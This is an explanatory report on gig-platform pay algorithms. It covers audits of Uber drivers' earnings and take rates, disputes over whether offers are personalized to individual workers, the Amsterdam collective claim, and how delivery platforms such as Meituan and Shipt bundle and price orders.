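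Senator Lee wrote to both companies in July 2026, a decade after the first drivers noticed the mismatch, to ask whether they now calculate fares and driver pay independently, when that began, who approved it and why.

### What happened to drivers' pay in Britain

Binns and colleagues carried out the most detailed independent audit of the change. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps drivers use their legal right to a copy of their personal data. Using that right, 258 British drivers contributed records of more than 1.5 million Uber trips from 2016 to 2024. Each response contained 40 to 45 files, and the payment records had no trip numbers, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by time. They also showed early charts to 15 drivers, whose questions helped them decide what to measure.

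The researchers compared the year before Uber introduced dynamic pay with the year after. These figures are adjusted for inflation but not for fuel, insurance and other costs:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per engaged hour | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough utilization rate of 60 percent before and 53 percent after. If utilization had stayed at 60 percent, the lower pay per engaged hour would have reduced hourly pay, including waiting time, by about 66 pence. Longer waits therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the £3.14 drop. In most months since 2023, drivers in the sample spent more time waiting for jobs than carrying customers.

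A new pay algorithm could lengthen drivers' waits, for example if higher fares put customers off. But hiring more drivers would do the same under any pay system, and several drivers in the group of 15 blamed a recruitment drive, so longer waits in the audit may not be due to dynamic pay.

Averages for the whole sample also include drivers who joined after the change, and these newer drivers earned more than the established ones. To remove this effect, Binns and colleagues looked at the 114 drivers with data for every month of the two years. These drivers' average pay per hour, counting waiting time, fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21.

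The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change. Their earnings then diverged, although the gap narrowed somewhat toward the end of 2024. The researchers found no clear difference in hours or years of experience. Those who gained tended to accept more of the jobs they were offered, and more of their trips paid them about 76 percent of the fare, but neither difference was large.

### How a steady average can hide a larger cut

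Before dynamic pay, Uber took 25 percent of every fare. Afterwards, its mean share in the audit was still 25 percent, but the median was 29 percent. On some trips Uber kept more than half of the fare. On others it paid the driver more than the customer had paid, and these losses pulled the mean down. Only 46 percent of drivers received an average of 75 percent or more of the fare.

The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) gives this as a rise in commission from around 25 to 29 percent, without mentioning that 29 is a median and that the mean hadn't moved. Yet the unchanged mean is misleading too, because it counts every trip equally, however much the customer paid. Take two fares of £10 and £40:

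| | Uber keeps from £10 | Uber keeps from £40 | Mean take rate | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commission | £2.50 (25%) | £10 (25%) | 25% | £12.50 |
| Variable take rate | £1 (10%) | £16 (40%) | 25% | £17 |

The mean take rate is 25 percent in both cases, but under the variable rate Uber keeps 34 percent of what customers pay in total, and the drivers' total falls from £37.50 to £33. A company could make this change and still truthfully report a stable average take rate.

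Binns and colleagues found that when customers paid more per minute, Uber took a larger share and drivers earned less per minute in absolute terms. The lower earnings are hard to explain as a side effect of flat bonuses, which would not make a driver earn less when the customer paid more.

The researchers also calculated Uber's surplus, which is the fares minus the drivers' pay, for each hour on a trip. Like the take rate, the surplus is not all profit. It averaged £8.47 from January 2020 to February 2022 and £11.70 from March 2023 to October 2024, a rise of 38 percent. The year in between is missing because Uber's records stopped showing what customers paid.

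Binns and colleagues adjust their pay comparison for inflation but don't mention adjusting the surplus. Retail prices in Britain rose by roughly a quarter between the two periods, so if the surplus figures are unadjusted, the real increase is closer to 10 percent than 38.

### Did pay become harder to predict?

Drivers told Binns and colleagues that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers used a linear regression, a statistical model that adds up weighted factors, to predict pay from more than 60 variables such as distance, duration and time of day. They trained it on trips from one year and tested it on trips from another. The model's score (R²) is 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than guessing the average, and negative if they are worse than that.

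| Trained on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2017 | 2023 | 0.79 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.83 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |

The researchers emphasize the collapse in 2023 and conclude that the change devalued what drivers had learned over the years. The other scores make this doubtful, because models trained on trips from 2017 and 2019 predicted pay under the new system quite well. That should not happen if the old patterns had become useless.

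A score of −54 means the predictions were wildly wrong, but a change in how Uber recorded a single variable could cause that, and Uber did change its records in February 2022. The researchers acknowledge that pay in 2024 was easy to predict from pay in 2023, so the new system is not random. Drivers may still find it unpredictable, because they don't have the formula or a model with 60 variables.

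### What the audit leaves open, and Uber's reply

The 258 drivers are a small share of Uber's roughly 100,000 in Britain, and they volunteered. Drivers who are unhappy with their pay are probably more likely to ask a campaigning organization to retrieve their data. Following the same 114 drivers over time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since drivers whose pay had just fallen had the most reason to volunteer.

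The audit also has no comparison group that stayed on the old system. Binns and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pay from changes in demand, traffic, the number of drivers or drivers' own behavior. The audit is therefore good evidence that these drivers' hourly pay fell, but much weaker evidence that dynamic pay caused the fall.

Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures" (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). It said the percentage it keeps, averaged over a week, had been stable for several years, though it varies between weeks and drivers. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), the company added that British drivers took home more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up on the year before.

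All of this could be true without contradicting the audit. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer. The audit also found a stable average take rate. Uber calculates its weekly figure differently, subtracting customers' discounts and third-party fees from its share. The reply doesn't include a figure for pay per hour logged in, which Uber could calculate for every driver in the country.

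Some of the campaigners' claims also go beyond the audit. TaxiPoint reports an estimate by Worker Info Exchange that British drivers lost $1.6 billion in a year (the currency is as TaxiPoint prints it). The estimate assumes that Uber's share rose from 20 to 30 percent, as it did worldwide, but the mean share for Britain in the audit stayed at 25 percent.

### American estimates of the take rate

In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that lets American drivers share their Uber records with researchers. They built it with a Colorado union, which recruited 45 drivers. The data cover 76,625 rides between January 2017 and November 2024, with an average take rate of 30 percent.

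The take rate peaked at about 44 percent around 2021 and 2022, when Uber was introducing upfront pay to many American cities, and fell to about 24 percent in 2024 before rising again. Calacci and colleagues could not tell which rides used which pay system, so they don't attribute the peak or the fall to upfront pay.

The surveyed drivers guessed, on average, that Uber's take rate was 55 percent. The actual rate for those drivers was 33 percent, and they considered 21 percent fair. Uber therefore took more than they thought it should, but less than they believed it did.

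Calacci and colleagues removed rides on which Uber lost money, which raises the average. But the 30 percent figure also counts tips as part of what customers paid, so it may understate Uber's share, as the mean in the British audit may. The average fee was $7.44 on an average payment of $24.71, of which $2.82 was a tip. Without tips, Uber's fees come to 34 percent of what customers paid.

During surges, the most common take rate was 39 percent, compared with 27 percent at other times. Customers paid $30.64 on an average surge ride, about $6 more than on the average ride overall, while drivers' base pay was only 20 cents higher. However, base pay may not include surge bonuses, so drivers probably received more than 20 cents of the extra $6.

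Sherman's estimates are higher. Ocampo reports that Sherman's 2025 analysis found an increase from about 32 percent when upfront pay began to 42 percent at the end of 2024. The analysis used more than 24,000 trips, according to *The Algorithm Scandal Behind Uber's $4+ Billion Cash Grab*, a blog post by GigU, which makes an earnings app for drivers.

Business Insider's *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) covers Sherman's newer study, which puts Uber's share above 50 percent in some cities in 2026. Sherman analyzed nine years of data on about 50,000 trips and found that fares and pay began to diverge in 2019, when Uber cut drivers' rates, and that the gap grew much faster from 2022. But all the trips came from three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, whom GigU had put in touch with him. Their data can show how Uber's treatment of them changed over the years, but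 three drivers are far too few to establish a national average.

*Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025) uses a much larger dataset, drivers' tax data for more than 1.4 million trips. It too reports that the amount Uber kept per trip rose steeply from its 2019 average of $4.69.

### Why one company can have two take rates

Uber disputes Sherman's estimates and says it kept an average of 21 percent of each fare in the third quarter of 2025. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as the company's share.

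Ocampo reproduces a driver's pay statement in which Uber assigned 45 percent of the customers' payments to the driver and 17 percent to itself. The other 38 percent went to taxes and "operational expenses," including insurance. Uber's take rate that week was 17 percent if it excludes these taxes and expenses, and 55 percent if it includes them.

Uber has a reasonable case for leaving out taxes and insurance premiums, since it can't keep money it has to pass on. Ocampo replies that drivers pay for fuel, repairs and the declining value of their cars, and that Uber doesn't subtract these costs when it calculates the drivers' share. The 17 percent figure is closer to what Uber earns from the trips, and the 45 percent figure shows how much of the customers' money reached the driver.

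Insurance makes up much of the gap. The analytics firm Gridwise estimates that it takes more than 20 percent of the fare, according to The Drive. But Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026) quotes Uber as saying that the amount listed for insurance and operating expenses on a driver's receipt "is not specifically tied to per-trip insurance costs," and reports that some of the money goes to Aleka, an insurer that Uber owns. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of this amount is a cost and how much stays within the company.

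A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would require Uber and Lyft to pay drivers at least 75 percent of what the customer pays. If insurance really takes more than 20 percent of the customer's payment, less than 5 percent would be left for everything else, and the companies would have to raise prices, cut costs or leave some markets. If part of the insurance charge is really margin, they could comply with smaller changes.

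Drivers' pay per trip can rise even as the platform's fees rise faster. In the most recent figures, from Gridwise, Uber's median price in the second quarter of 2026 was $18.01, up 10.3 percent from a year earlier, while its average fee per trip rose 14 percent to $5.30. Lyft's average fee rose 26.4 percent to $3.11. A shift toward premium rides probably explains some of these increases. Insurance costs per trip had fallen earlier in the year.

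Drivers' average gross pay per trip across the industry reached $15.78, passing the 2021 record. That is better for drivers than a rising take rate suggests, but gross pay per trip leaves out their costs and the time between trips. In the British audit, most of the fall in hourly pay came from longer waits, which neither pay per trip nor the take rate measures.

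## Whether pay is tailored to the individual worker

Once a platform stops paying drivers a fixed share of the fare, it can offer two drivers different amounts for the same trip. Many drivers believe that Uber does this and offers each driver as little as they will accept. Uber denies it. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "personalized pay" to mean several practices, including some that Uber describes openly.

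### Job-based pay, bonuses and tailored offers

Under dynamic pay, an offer can depend on the distance, destination, traffic and demand without depending on who receives it. Uber argues that pay has to vary this way once drivers can see where a trip is going. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2025* (2025), which covers Europe, describes a test that began in Warsaw in 2021, in which the company showed drivers more details of each trip but still paid them mainly by time and distance. The share of requests that ended in a completed trip fell significantly compared with Kraków, where drivers saw no extra details. Uber doesn't publish the size of the fall, but drivers who can see more about each trip have an obvious reason to be choosier.

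Bonuses can depend on the worker as well as the job. In California, drivers in Uber's rewards program, Uber Pro, collect points that put them in the Blue, Gold, Platinum or Diamond tier for the next period. Uber also mentions using historical data for drivers' "tailored promotions", but it doesn't explain how it tailors them. If one driver were offered £20 for completing 20 trips and another were offered £60 for the same number, their pay would differ by £2 per trip even if all their base offers were the same.

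Uber denies that a worker's base offer depends on their own history, such as how often they have accepted low-paying trips.

A platform can also use a worker's history when it assigns jobs. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2026* (2026), which covers the United States, describes a system that does this to improve safety. If a new customer requests a late-night ride from an area known for nightlife, the software may favor experienced drivers with a good record on such trips. Uber credits the system with a 10 percent reduction in the rate of reported sexual assault and misconduct.

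Few people would object to that use, but the same technique could send low-paying trips to the drivers most likely to take them. Each trip would pay the same to any driver, but a driver's past acceptances would still reduce what they earn.

### Dubal's account of algorithmic wage discrimination

The best-known critique of these practices is Veena Dubal's *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023). Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, uses the term for paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, set using constantly changing formulas and detailed data on "location, individual behavior, demand, supply, or other factors". Her definition also covers decisions about who gets which job, because they affect hourly pay.

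This definition is broad enough to cover ordinary dynamic pay, since data on location and demand would satisfy it. Dubal also makes a narrower claim, that platforms can pay workers "perhaps" as little as the system determines they may accept. She compares this to price discrimination, in which a company charges each customer as much as it thinks they will pay. In an interview in Michigan Public's *When your boss is an algorithm* (2023), she dropped the "perhaps" and said the algorithms know how much a worker will accept for a particular ride.

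Dubal distinguishes two kinds of pay. One depends only on measured productivity, and she finds it mostly among employees. The other also uses supply, demand and personal data to minimize labor costs, and she finds it mostly in on-demand work. One of her examples is the small companies that deliver parcels for Amazon. Their drivers were penalized and lost bonuses when cameras in the vans recorded other cars cutting in front of them. A White House document treated this as a faulty safety system. Dubal suggests that the payment system itself causes the harm, in which case more accurate cameras would not remove it.

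Her evidence comes from ethnography. Over several years, she spent time with on-demand workers who were organizing and listened to their accounts. This method is well suited to finding out how unpredictable pay affects people's working days and what they consider fair. It can also uncover practices that companies don't publish, which other researchers can then test for.

Ethnography can't reveal which data an algorithm uses. If a driver accepts everything for a month and their offers then fall, the platform may have profiled them, or demand may have dropped for everyone nearby. The driver sees only their own offers, so they can't tell which happened. Workers who join a campaign are also likely to have more complaints than those who don't, so their accounts can't show how common a practice is.

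In response to Dubal, Uber said it doesn't consider a driver's acceptance rate, total earnings or past trips when it calculates fares. A Lyft representative called her paper "biased". Uber's reply contradicts her narrower claim, but even the dynamic pay Uber describes counts as algorithmic wage discrimination under her broad definition.

### How a platform could estimate reservation pay

A platform can't see a worker's reservation pay, but it can see which offers they accept. Suppose a driver takes comparable jobs at £11 and £9 and refuses one at £8. Their reservation pay is probably between £8 and £9. Real jobs are never identical, and the same driver may accept less late at night or when rent is due, so the software would estimate a probability of acceptance at each level of pay. It would then choose the offer w that maximizes

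expected margin = p(w) × (V − w)

where p(w) is the probability that the worker accepts and V is what the job is worth to the platform before it pays the worker. In this invented example, V is £15. Dana accepts most offers and Eli is choosier.

| Offer | Dana: chance, expected margin | Eli: chance, expected margin | Average of both: chance, expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| £7 | 80%, £6.40 | 10%, £0.80 | 45%, £3.60 |
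| £9 | 90%, £5.40 | 40%, £2.40 | 65%, £3.90 |
| £11 | 95%, £3.80 | 85%, £3.40 | 90%, £3.60 |

If the platform uses only the average, it offers both drivers £9. If it uses each driver's history, it offers Dana £7 and Eli £11. Personalization helps Eli, hurts Dana, and raises the platform's expected margin on the two offers from £7.80 to £9.80.

Uber's public descriptions fit software that uses averages. In Computer Weekly's *Uber introduces dynamic pricing algorithm in London*, the company says it aims for "the best price to appeal to the drivers in the area". James Farrar, then general secretary of the App Drivers and Couriers Union, objected that the software still learns from personal data, because records of trips and locations relate to identifiable people. Both statements can be true, because software that uses averages also learns from Dana's acceptances. Her acceptances then lower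 the offers to every driver in the area, not only hers.

### Who gains from personalized pay

For simplicity, suppose the platform knows each worker's reservation pay exactly. Dana will do a job for £6 and Eli for £10, and there are two jobs, one for each of them. The table shows how many jobs get done and what the platform keeps.

| Value of each job | £6 for both | £10 for both | £6 for Dana, £10 for Eli |
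|---|---|---|---|
| £15 | 1 job, £9 | 2 jobs, £10 | 2 jobs, £14 |
| £13 | 1 job, £7 | 2 jobs, £6 | 2 jobs, £10 |

When each ride is worth £15, a platform that has to pay everyone the same chooses £10. Both rides get done, and Dana gets £4 more than her minimum. Personalized pay would move that £4 to the platform without producing any more rides.

When each job is worth £13, the platform's best uniform pay is £6, so Eli turns down his job and a customer goes without a ride. With personalized pay, both workers take their jobs and the platform earns another £3. The customer may also gain, but neither worker does, because Dana still gets £6 and Eli gets £10, which is only just enough to make the job worth his time.

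Total worker income would be a misleading measure here. It rises from £6 to £16 in the £13 case, although neither worker is better off after counting their time and costs. A platform that judged its pay system by total driver income, as DiDi judged its dispatch system, would record a large improvement.

A ban on personalized pay, like the one vetoed in Colorado, would protect Dana's £4 in the £15 case but lose a ride in the £13 case. Requiring the platform to pay £10 for each job would get both jobs done in either case. When jobs are worth £13, the platform would make only £1 less than it would by paying the uniform £6 it would otherwise choose. But in practice, a regulator would not know the right figure.

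*Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026), a preliminary economics paper, adds the problem of learning what each driver will accept. In its model, a platform makes a driver an offer, observes the response and then makes another. Suppose the £15 jobs come in two rounds. If the platform offers both workers £6 in the first round, only Dana accepts, and it keeps £9. In the second round, it can use what it learned to offer Dana £6 and the other worker £10, and it keeps £14. Its total is £23, compared with £20 if it had paid both workers £10 in both rounds.

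Dana can undermine this by declining the £6, because the platform would then mistake her for someone like Eli and offer her £10 in the second round. Kala concludes that drivers can raise their pay by rejecting some good offers early on. This is hardest for drivers who need money today, who are also likely to have the lowest reservation pay.

### The Amsterdam claim and Uber's denial

On September 2, 2026, the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective claim against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court, covering about 241,000 drivers in the EU and Britain. It had sent Uber a formal letter in November 2025 demanding that the company stop using AI to set pay, according to *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025), an invitation from the European Trade Union Confederation.

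The claimants allege that Uber's pay and dispatch systems make automated decisions about drivers, including by profiling them, in breach of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They also allege that Uber unlawfully trained its algorithms on drivers' data. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports a further allegation that Uber sent that data outside the EU without proper safeguards. The claimants want compensation and an order to stop these practices.

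In the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, drivers describe different offers for the same job, and low offers for the return journey after a long trip because the software calculates that they won't want to drive home empty. Low offers for return trips would not require a profile of the driver. The software could learn that most drivers in a remote town accept little for a ride back to the city, and offer all of them the same low sum.

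Oxera, an economics consultancy that the claimants commissioned, estimates that dynamic pay has cost affected British drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and Dutch drivers €7,500 a year since 2022. It estimates that hourly pay fell in real terms by £3.44 for the British drivers and €7.15 for the Dutch. These estimates cover the whole pay system. Even if they are right, they can't show whether Uber tailors offers to individuals, since average pay could fall by the same amount if everyone received the same lower offers.

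The claimants also have a financial interest in high estimates. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* explains that an outside company, Innsworth Capital, is funding the case and may receive up to 25 percent of drivers' compensation if it succeeds.

Uber denies the allegations. It says it doesn't adjust a trip's price for an individual driver's behavior or use drivers' history of accepting and rejecting trips to personalize offers. It says its software uses real-time information about the trip, and that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips.

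Critics often answer this denial by citing Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, who told investors that Uber could do better at choosing which trips to offer each driver, using the driver's preferences or "behavioural patterns". The Irish Examiner dates the remark to 2023, but Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’* places it in an earnings call on February 7, after the company's 2023 results, so he apparently made it in 2024.

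Khosrowshahi was talking about dispatch when he said that some drivers want long trips, others want short ones or airport runs, and drivers could benefit from getting more of the trips they like. But he went on to describe the goal as "the right trip, at the right price, to the right driver", and said Uber now made "point estimates for every single trip based on the driver". Those words are harder to reconcile with pay that ignores who the driver is. An Uber spokesperson said he meant drivers' preferences, not individual prices. His answer was unscripted and may have been loosely worded, so it is a good reason to examine the software but weak evidence of what it does.

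Uber's written reports are less specific than its spokespeople's statements. Its European report states that upfront fares "are not personalised" and don't use a driver's gender, race, ethnicity, type of device or battery level. It doesn't mention acceptance history. In the American report, Uber promises not to personalize prices, but a footnote limits this promise to consumers, and Uber makes no such promise there about drivers' pay. These omissions prove little, since spokespeople have explicitly denied using acceptance history, but Uber could easily correct them.

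### Different offers for the same trip

Drivers have tried to test this themselves. Michigan Public describes two brothers who sat in the same room with their Uber apps open. They saw nearly identical jobs, but one brother's offers were slightly better. Uber pointed out that drivers of electric vehicles get a $1 bonus per ride.

Gardner's *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room* describes a larger test, in which the media organization More Perfect Union had seven drivers in West Hollywood, California, put their phones on a table and compare offers.

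| | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Length of test | About 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Rides offered to more than one driver | 46 | 32 |
| Rides with different offers | 29 | 31 |
| Average gap when offers differed | $0.12 | $1.54 |

The test shows that drivers sitting together can get different offers for the same ride. It can't show why, because Gardner doesn't report the drivers' histories or whether those who usually accepted more offers were offered lower pay. Uber's gap between the highest and lowest offers grew from 7 cents when two drivers' offers differed to 15 cents when more than three did. Random variation would produce the same pattern, since that gap tends to grow as more offers are compared.

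Uber has explained why customers see different prices for seemingly identical trips, and the same causes could affect drivers. Prices change by the second, and two phones side by side can report slightly different locations, which changes the estimated route. Uber also runs pricing experiments, so two drivers might get different offers because Uber randomly assigned them to different groups. Differences in timing and location could plausibly account for the 12-cent gap. They explain Lyft's $1.54 gap less convincingly, but an experiment or a bonus could produce a gap of that size.

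Sergio Avedian, who helped run the test, argued that even a penny's difference matters over 2.7 billion trips a quarter. A penny per trip would come to $27 million a quarter. But Uber would save that money only if the differences lowered the average offer. If one driver gets 6 cents more than average and another gets 6 cents less, Uber saves nothing.

### What researchers have found in trip records

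Trip records cover far more drivers than a test done around a table. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026), an article in the trade publication HRD, reported that two research teams had documented how algorithmic pay finds the lowest sum a worker will accept. The teams are Len Sherman's at Columbia and the Oxford researchers behind the British audit. Their findings raise serious questions about Uber's share of fares, but they don't establish that its pay system finds the lowest sum a worker will accept.

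Sherman compared 100 nearly identical trips by one driver, in the same vehicle on the same 60-mile road. The insurance and operating expenses that Uber reported for these trips ranged from $13.75 to $50. The customer's price and the driver's pay explained the differences, with higher reported expenses when the customer paid more and when the driver got less. The time, day and type of service did not explain them.

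Sellers concludes that the algorithm "is pricing workers". But the trips all belong to one driver, so they can't be used to tell whether another driver would have got a different offer. The pattern could also be a result of arithmetic. If Uber sets the fare, the driver's pay and its own fee, and labels the rest as expenses, then a higher fare or lower pay increases the expenses. That would be a good reason to doubt that the label is accurate, but it wouldn't be evidence that pay depends on the driver's history.

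In the British audit, Binns and colleagues found that inequality between drivers increased after dynamic pay began. Personalized offers could cause this, but so could differences in where drivers work and which trips they choose. The accuracy of the audit's pay models doesn't show whether pay is personalized. A good fit could partly reflect personalization if the models' 60 or so variables include data about the driver, and if they don't, personalization could still account for some of the variation the models don't explain.

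Kala's study comes closest to directly testing whether Uber tailors pay to individual drivers. It uses data on 1.9 million trips by 647 American Uber drivers between January 2021 and June 2025, and compares markets that switched to upfront pay in 2022 with markets that kept the old formula. If Uber learns from drivers' decisions the lowest pay each will accept, drivers who reject fewer offers should lose more from the switch.

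Kala found that base pay fell by an estimated $1.27 per trip for a driver who never rejects offers, and that the drop was 11 cents smaller for each additional 10 percentage points in a driver's rejection rate. The 11-cent estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent range from slightly below zero to about 22 cents. Kala had rejection rates only for each driver's most recent three months, which for many drivers came after the switch. When Kala used an estimate of the rate before the switch, the result was not statistically significant.

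A larger problem is that choosy drivers could earn more under upfront pay even if Uber doesn't personalize it. Suppose Uber offers two drivers the same two equally long trips, one for $8 and one for $14. A driver who accepts both averages $11 per trip, and a driver who rejects the $8 trip averages $14. Under the old system, neither driver could see the pay in advance, so the choosy driver couldn't pick the better trip. Upfront pay therefore creates a $3 gap between them even though their offers are identical.

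Uber's ability to learn from drivers' behavior was not the only thing that changed, although Kala writes that it was. Kala also explains, in the same paper, that drivers began to see the pay before accepting, and Uber's experience in Warsaw suggests that drivers turn down more trips when they know more about them. Kala's data contain no rejected offers, so Kala can't tell whether selective drivers received better offers or only chose better ones.

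The study also found that, after the switch, drivers waited about 1.6 minutes less between trips and customers' fares fell by $2.88. In the British audit, by contrast, drivers' waits grew longer.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A convincing test would have to randomly vary drivers' histories of accepting offers, then compare what they are offered for the same job. Researchers could recruit 200 drivers in one city with similar cars, ratings and Uber Pro tiers. For a month, a randomly chosen half would accept almost every offer, and the other half would refuse anything below a set rate per mile. The researchers would compensate both groups for any lost income.

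The drivers would then meet in mixed groups, as in West Hollywood, and record the offers they received at the same moment. Differences between drivers with the same instructions would show how much offers vary because of timing, location and Uber's own experiments. If the drivers who had accepted every offer were consistently offered less than the choosy ones, by more than this ordinary variation, their history would be the likely cause. Consumer Reports has shown that coordination on this scale is possible by having 174 volunteers check customers' prices on more than 40 routes at nearly the same moment.

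Researchers would also have to record the offers drivers received during normal work, because comparing offers for the same trip would not detect whether dispatch sent the worst-paying trips to drivers who accept everything. They would need many drivers as well as many offers, because a thousand offers to the same two people would mainly show how those two differ. If they found no difference, that result would apply only to the city and month they studied, since a platform might need longer to learn a driver's habits or might use other data.

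An auditor with access to Uber's software could get a clearer answer without asking anyone to refuse work. The auditor could take 10,000 past offers and recalculate each one with another driver's account and history, keeping the trip, time and market conditions the same. If the pay offered never changed, Uber's denial would be correct for base offers. Repeating the swap for dispatch and bonuses would show whether a driver's history affects their income in other ways.

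## Bundled orders, tips and time limits in delivery

Like drivers, couriers who deliver meals and groceries depend on dispatch and pay algorithms, but their work has its own complications. One courier can carry several orders at once, and the food may not be ready when the courier arrives. Tips can make up nearly half of a courier's earnings. The software often sets a deadline as well as the pay.

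### How dispatch builds a bundle

Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, handles more than 60 million orders a day. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*, explain how it assigns them. Every 30 seconds, the software collects a city's new orders. For each order, it works out the route each candidate courier would take with that order added, and scores the route on factors including how late the food would be and how much distance the order would add. It then has less than 10 seconds to look for the assignment of orders to couriers with the best total score.

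A courier may carry up to five orders at the noon peak, which makes matching much harder than it is for rides. Each bundle has to be scored as a whole, because two orders from neighboring restaurants to the same street fit together better than their separate scores indicate. The number of possible assignments grows with the square of the number of orders and couriers when each courier carries one order, and with the sixth power when each carries five. For 100 orders, that raises the count from ten thousand to a trillion, too many for the software to score.

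Meituan's software combines the goals of customers, restaurants, couriers and the platform into one score, using weights that change over the day. Liang and colleagues write that theory offers little guidance on choosing the weights, so Meituan has to decide how many extra meters of riding are worth a minute of a customer's time.

Since Meituan introduced the system in 2019, its average delivery time has fallen by 21 percent and the distance couriers travel per order by 24 percent. The company saves about $230 million a year. These headline results don't include couriers' hourly pay. Shorter routes let a courier deliver more orders in an hour, but the courier earns more only if pay per order doesn't fall by as much.

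### Who gains from a $9 bundle

Suppose two orders pay $6 each, and each takes 20 minutes if a courier delivers it separately. The platform offers them together for $9.

| | Two separate orders | Bundle, second order adds 5 minutes | Bundle, second order adds 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's pay | $12 | $9 | $9 |
| Engaged time | 40 minutes | 25 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Pay per engaged hour | $18 | $21.60 | $13.50 |

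If the second order adds 5 minutes, the bundle saves 15 minutes of work. The courier earns more per engaged hour and the platform saves $3, though one customer may get their food 5 minutes later. If the second order adds 20 minutes, the courier works the same 40 minutes as for separate orders but earns $3 less, and a customer may wait 20 minutes longer. The platform still saves $3, unless it has to refund someone for cold food. The courier breaks even when the second order adds 10 minutes, because separate orders pay $3 per 10 minutes.

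Waiting time raises the break-even point. If the courier normally waits 10 minutes after each job, two separate orders take an hour and pay $12, and the bundle breaks even when the second order adds 15 minutes. A second order that adds 12 minutes would therefore lower the courier's pay per engaged hour but raise their pay per hour logged in.

That assumes the courier finds the next job as quickly as before. If the platform bundled every order at this price and customers ordered no more than they do now, couriers as a group would earn $450 per 100 orders instead of $600, a quarter less, and wait longer between jobs. This would happen even though every courier offered a 5-minute bundle would be right to accept it. Orders would have to rise by a third to make up the difference. Lower delivery fees might bring in some of these orders, if the platform passed its savings on to customers.

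### Waiting for the kitchen

Nobody knows exactly how long a bundle will take when a courier accepts it. Liang and colleagues note that a slow kitchen can make a courier's other orders late too. If the first restaurant in the 5-minute bundle runs 10 minutes behind, the job takes 35 minutes and pays $15.43 per engaged hour, less than the separate orders would have paid without a delay. The courier is working during those 10 minutes, but a platform that pays by the order pays nothing extra for them. A pay floor based on time, like those for couriers in New York City and Seattle, can give the platform a reason to take such delays into account.

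Chuang's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020), a translation of an investigation by the Chinese magazine Renwu, describes these delays. One courier waited 40 minutes for a soup that the restaurant hadn't started when he arrived. Some noodle shops waited for the courier before cooking, to keep the noodles fresh. A former Meituan station manager said that restaurants could rate couriers but couriers couldn't rate restaurants.

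Meituan has since tried to shorten the waits by adjusting dispatch and giving restaurants a free device for managing when orders are ready. Couriers' waits at the restaurants in the trial fell 18 percent from a year earlier, according to Yun Fei (2026), in *美团推进算法治理优化*. This figure comes from Meituan itself, with no comparison to restaurants outside the trial.

### Shipt's change from a formula to a black box

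Shipt, an American grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target, used to pay its workers by a published formula of $5 per order plus 7.5 percent of the value of the groceries. An order worth $50 paid $8.75 before tips. In early 2020, Shipt began testing a new system, which workers called V2, without publishing its formula. The company said it had matched pay more closely to effort by including driving distance and time in the store as well as the order's value.

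Shipt had a reasonable argument for replacing its old formula, which paid $12.50 for $100 of groceries whether the worker had to find three items or fifty. But after the change, workers could no longer check their pay, and some reported that it had fallen.

With the nonprofit Coworker.org, workers began pooling screenshots of their pay records. At first, organizers copied each order into a spreadsheet by hand. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the text-message bot that replaced this work by reading the screenshots automatically. Workers who sent in at least ten orders could text "PAY" to find out how many of those orders Shipt had paid under V2 and what the old formula would have paid. "TIPS" gave their average tip, and "METRO" compared their pay with others' in their area.

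By October 2020, the bot had collected 5,684 orders from 201 workers. The researchers removed likely misreadings, such as a $16 payment that the software read as $6, along with very large orders and workers who had sent fewer than ten orders. That left 5,271 orders from 140 workers, and Shipt had paid 3,119 of those orders under V2.

Because the old formula was public, the researchers could calculate what each V2 order would have paid under it. The actual and calculated pay are for the same groceries on the same day, so changes in demand or in the mix of orders can't explain the difference. The British audit of Uber had no such comparison.

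V2 paid an average of 57 cents more per order. (The researchers call this 8 percent, although it is closer to 4 percent of the average payment. They may have averaged each worker's percentage change.) But 41 percent of the workers earned less than they would have under the old formula, and half of those lost at least 10 percent. Almost a third gained, and the remaining quarter or so presumably saw little change.

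The same workers lost out week after week, so bad luck with a few orders doesn't explain their losses. The researchers found no link to the state where people worked, and their only other information about them was their pay. The pattern is not evidence of personalized pay, because a formula that gave less weight to the price of groceries would consistently hurt people who took expensive orders, even if it ignored who they were.

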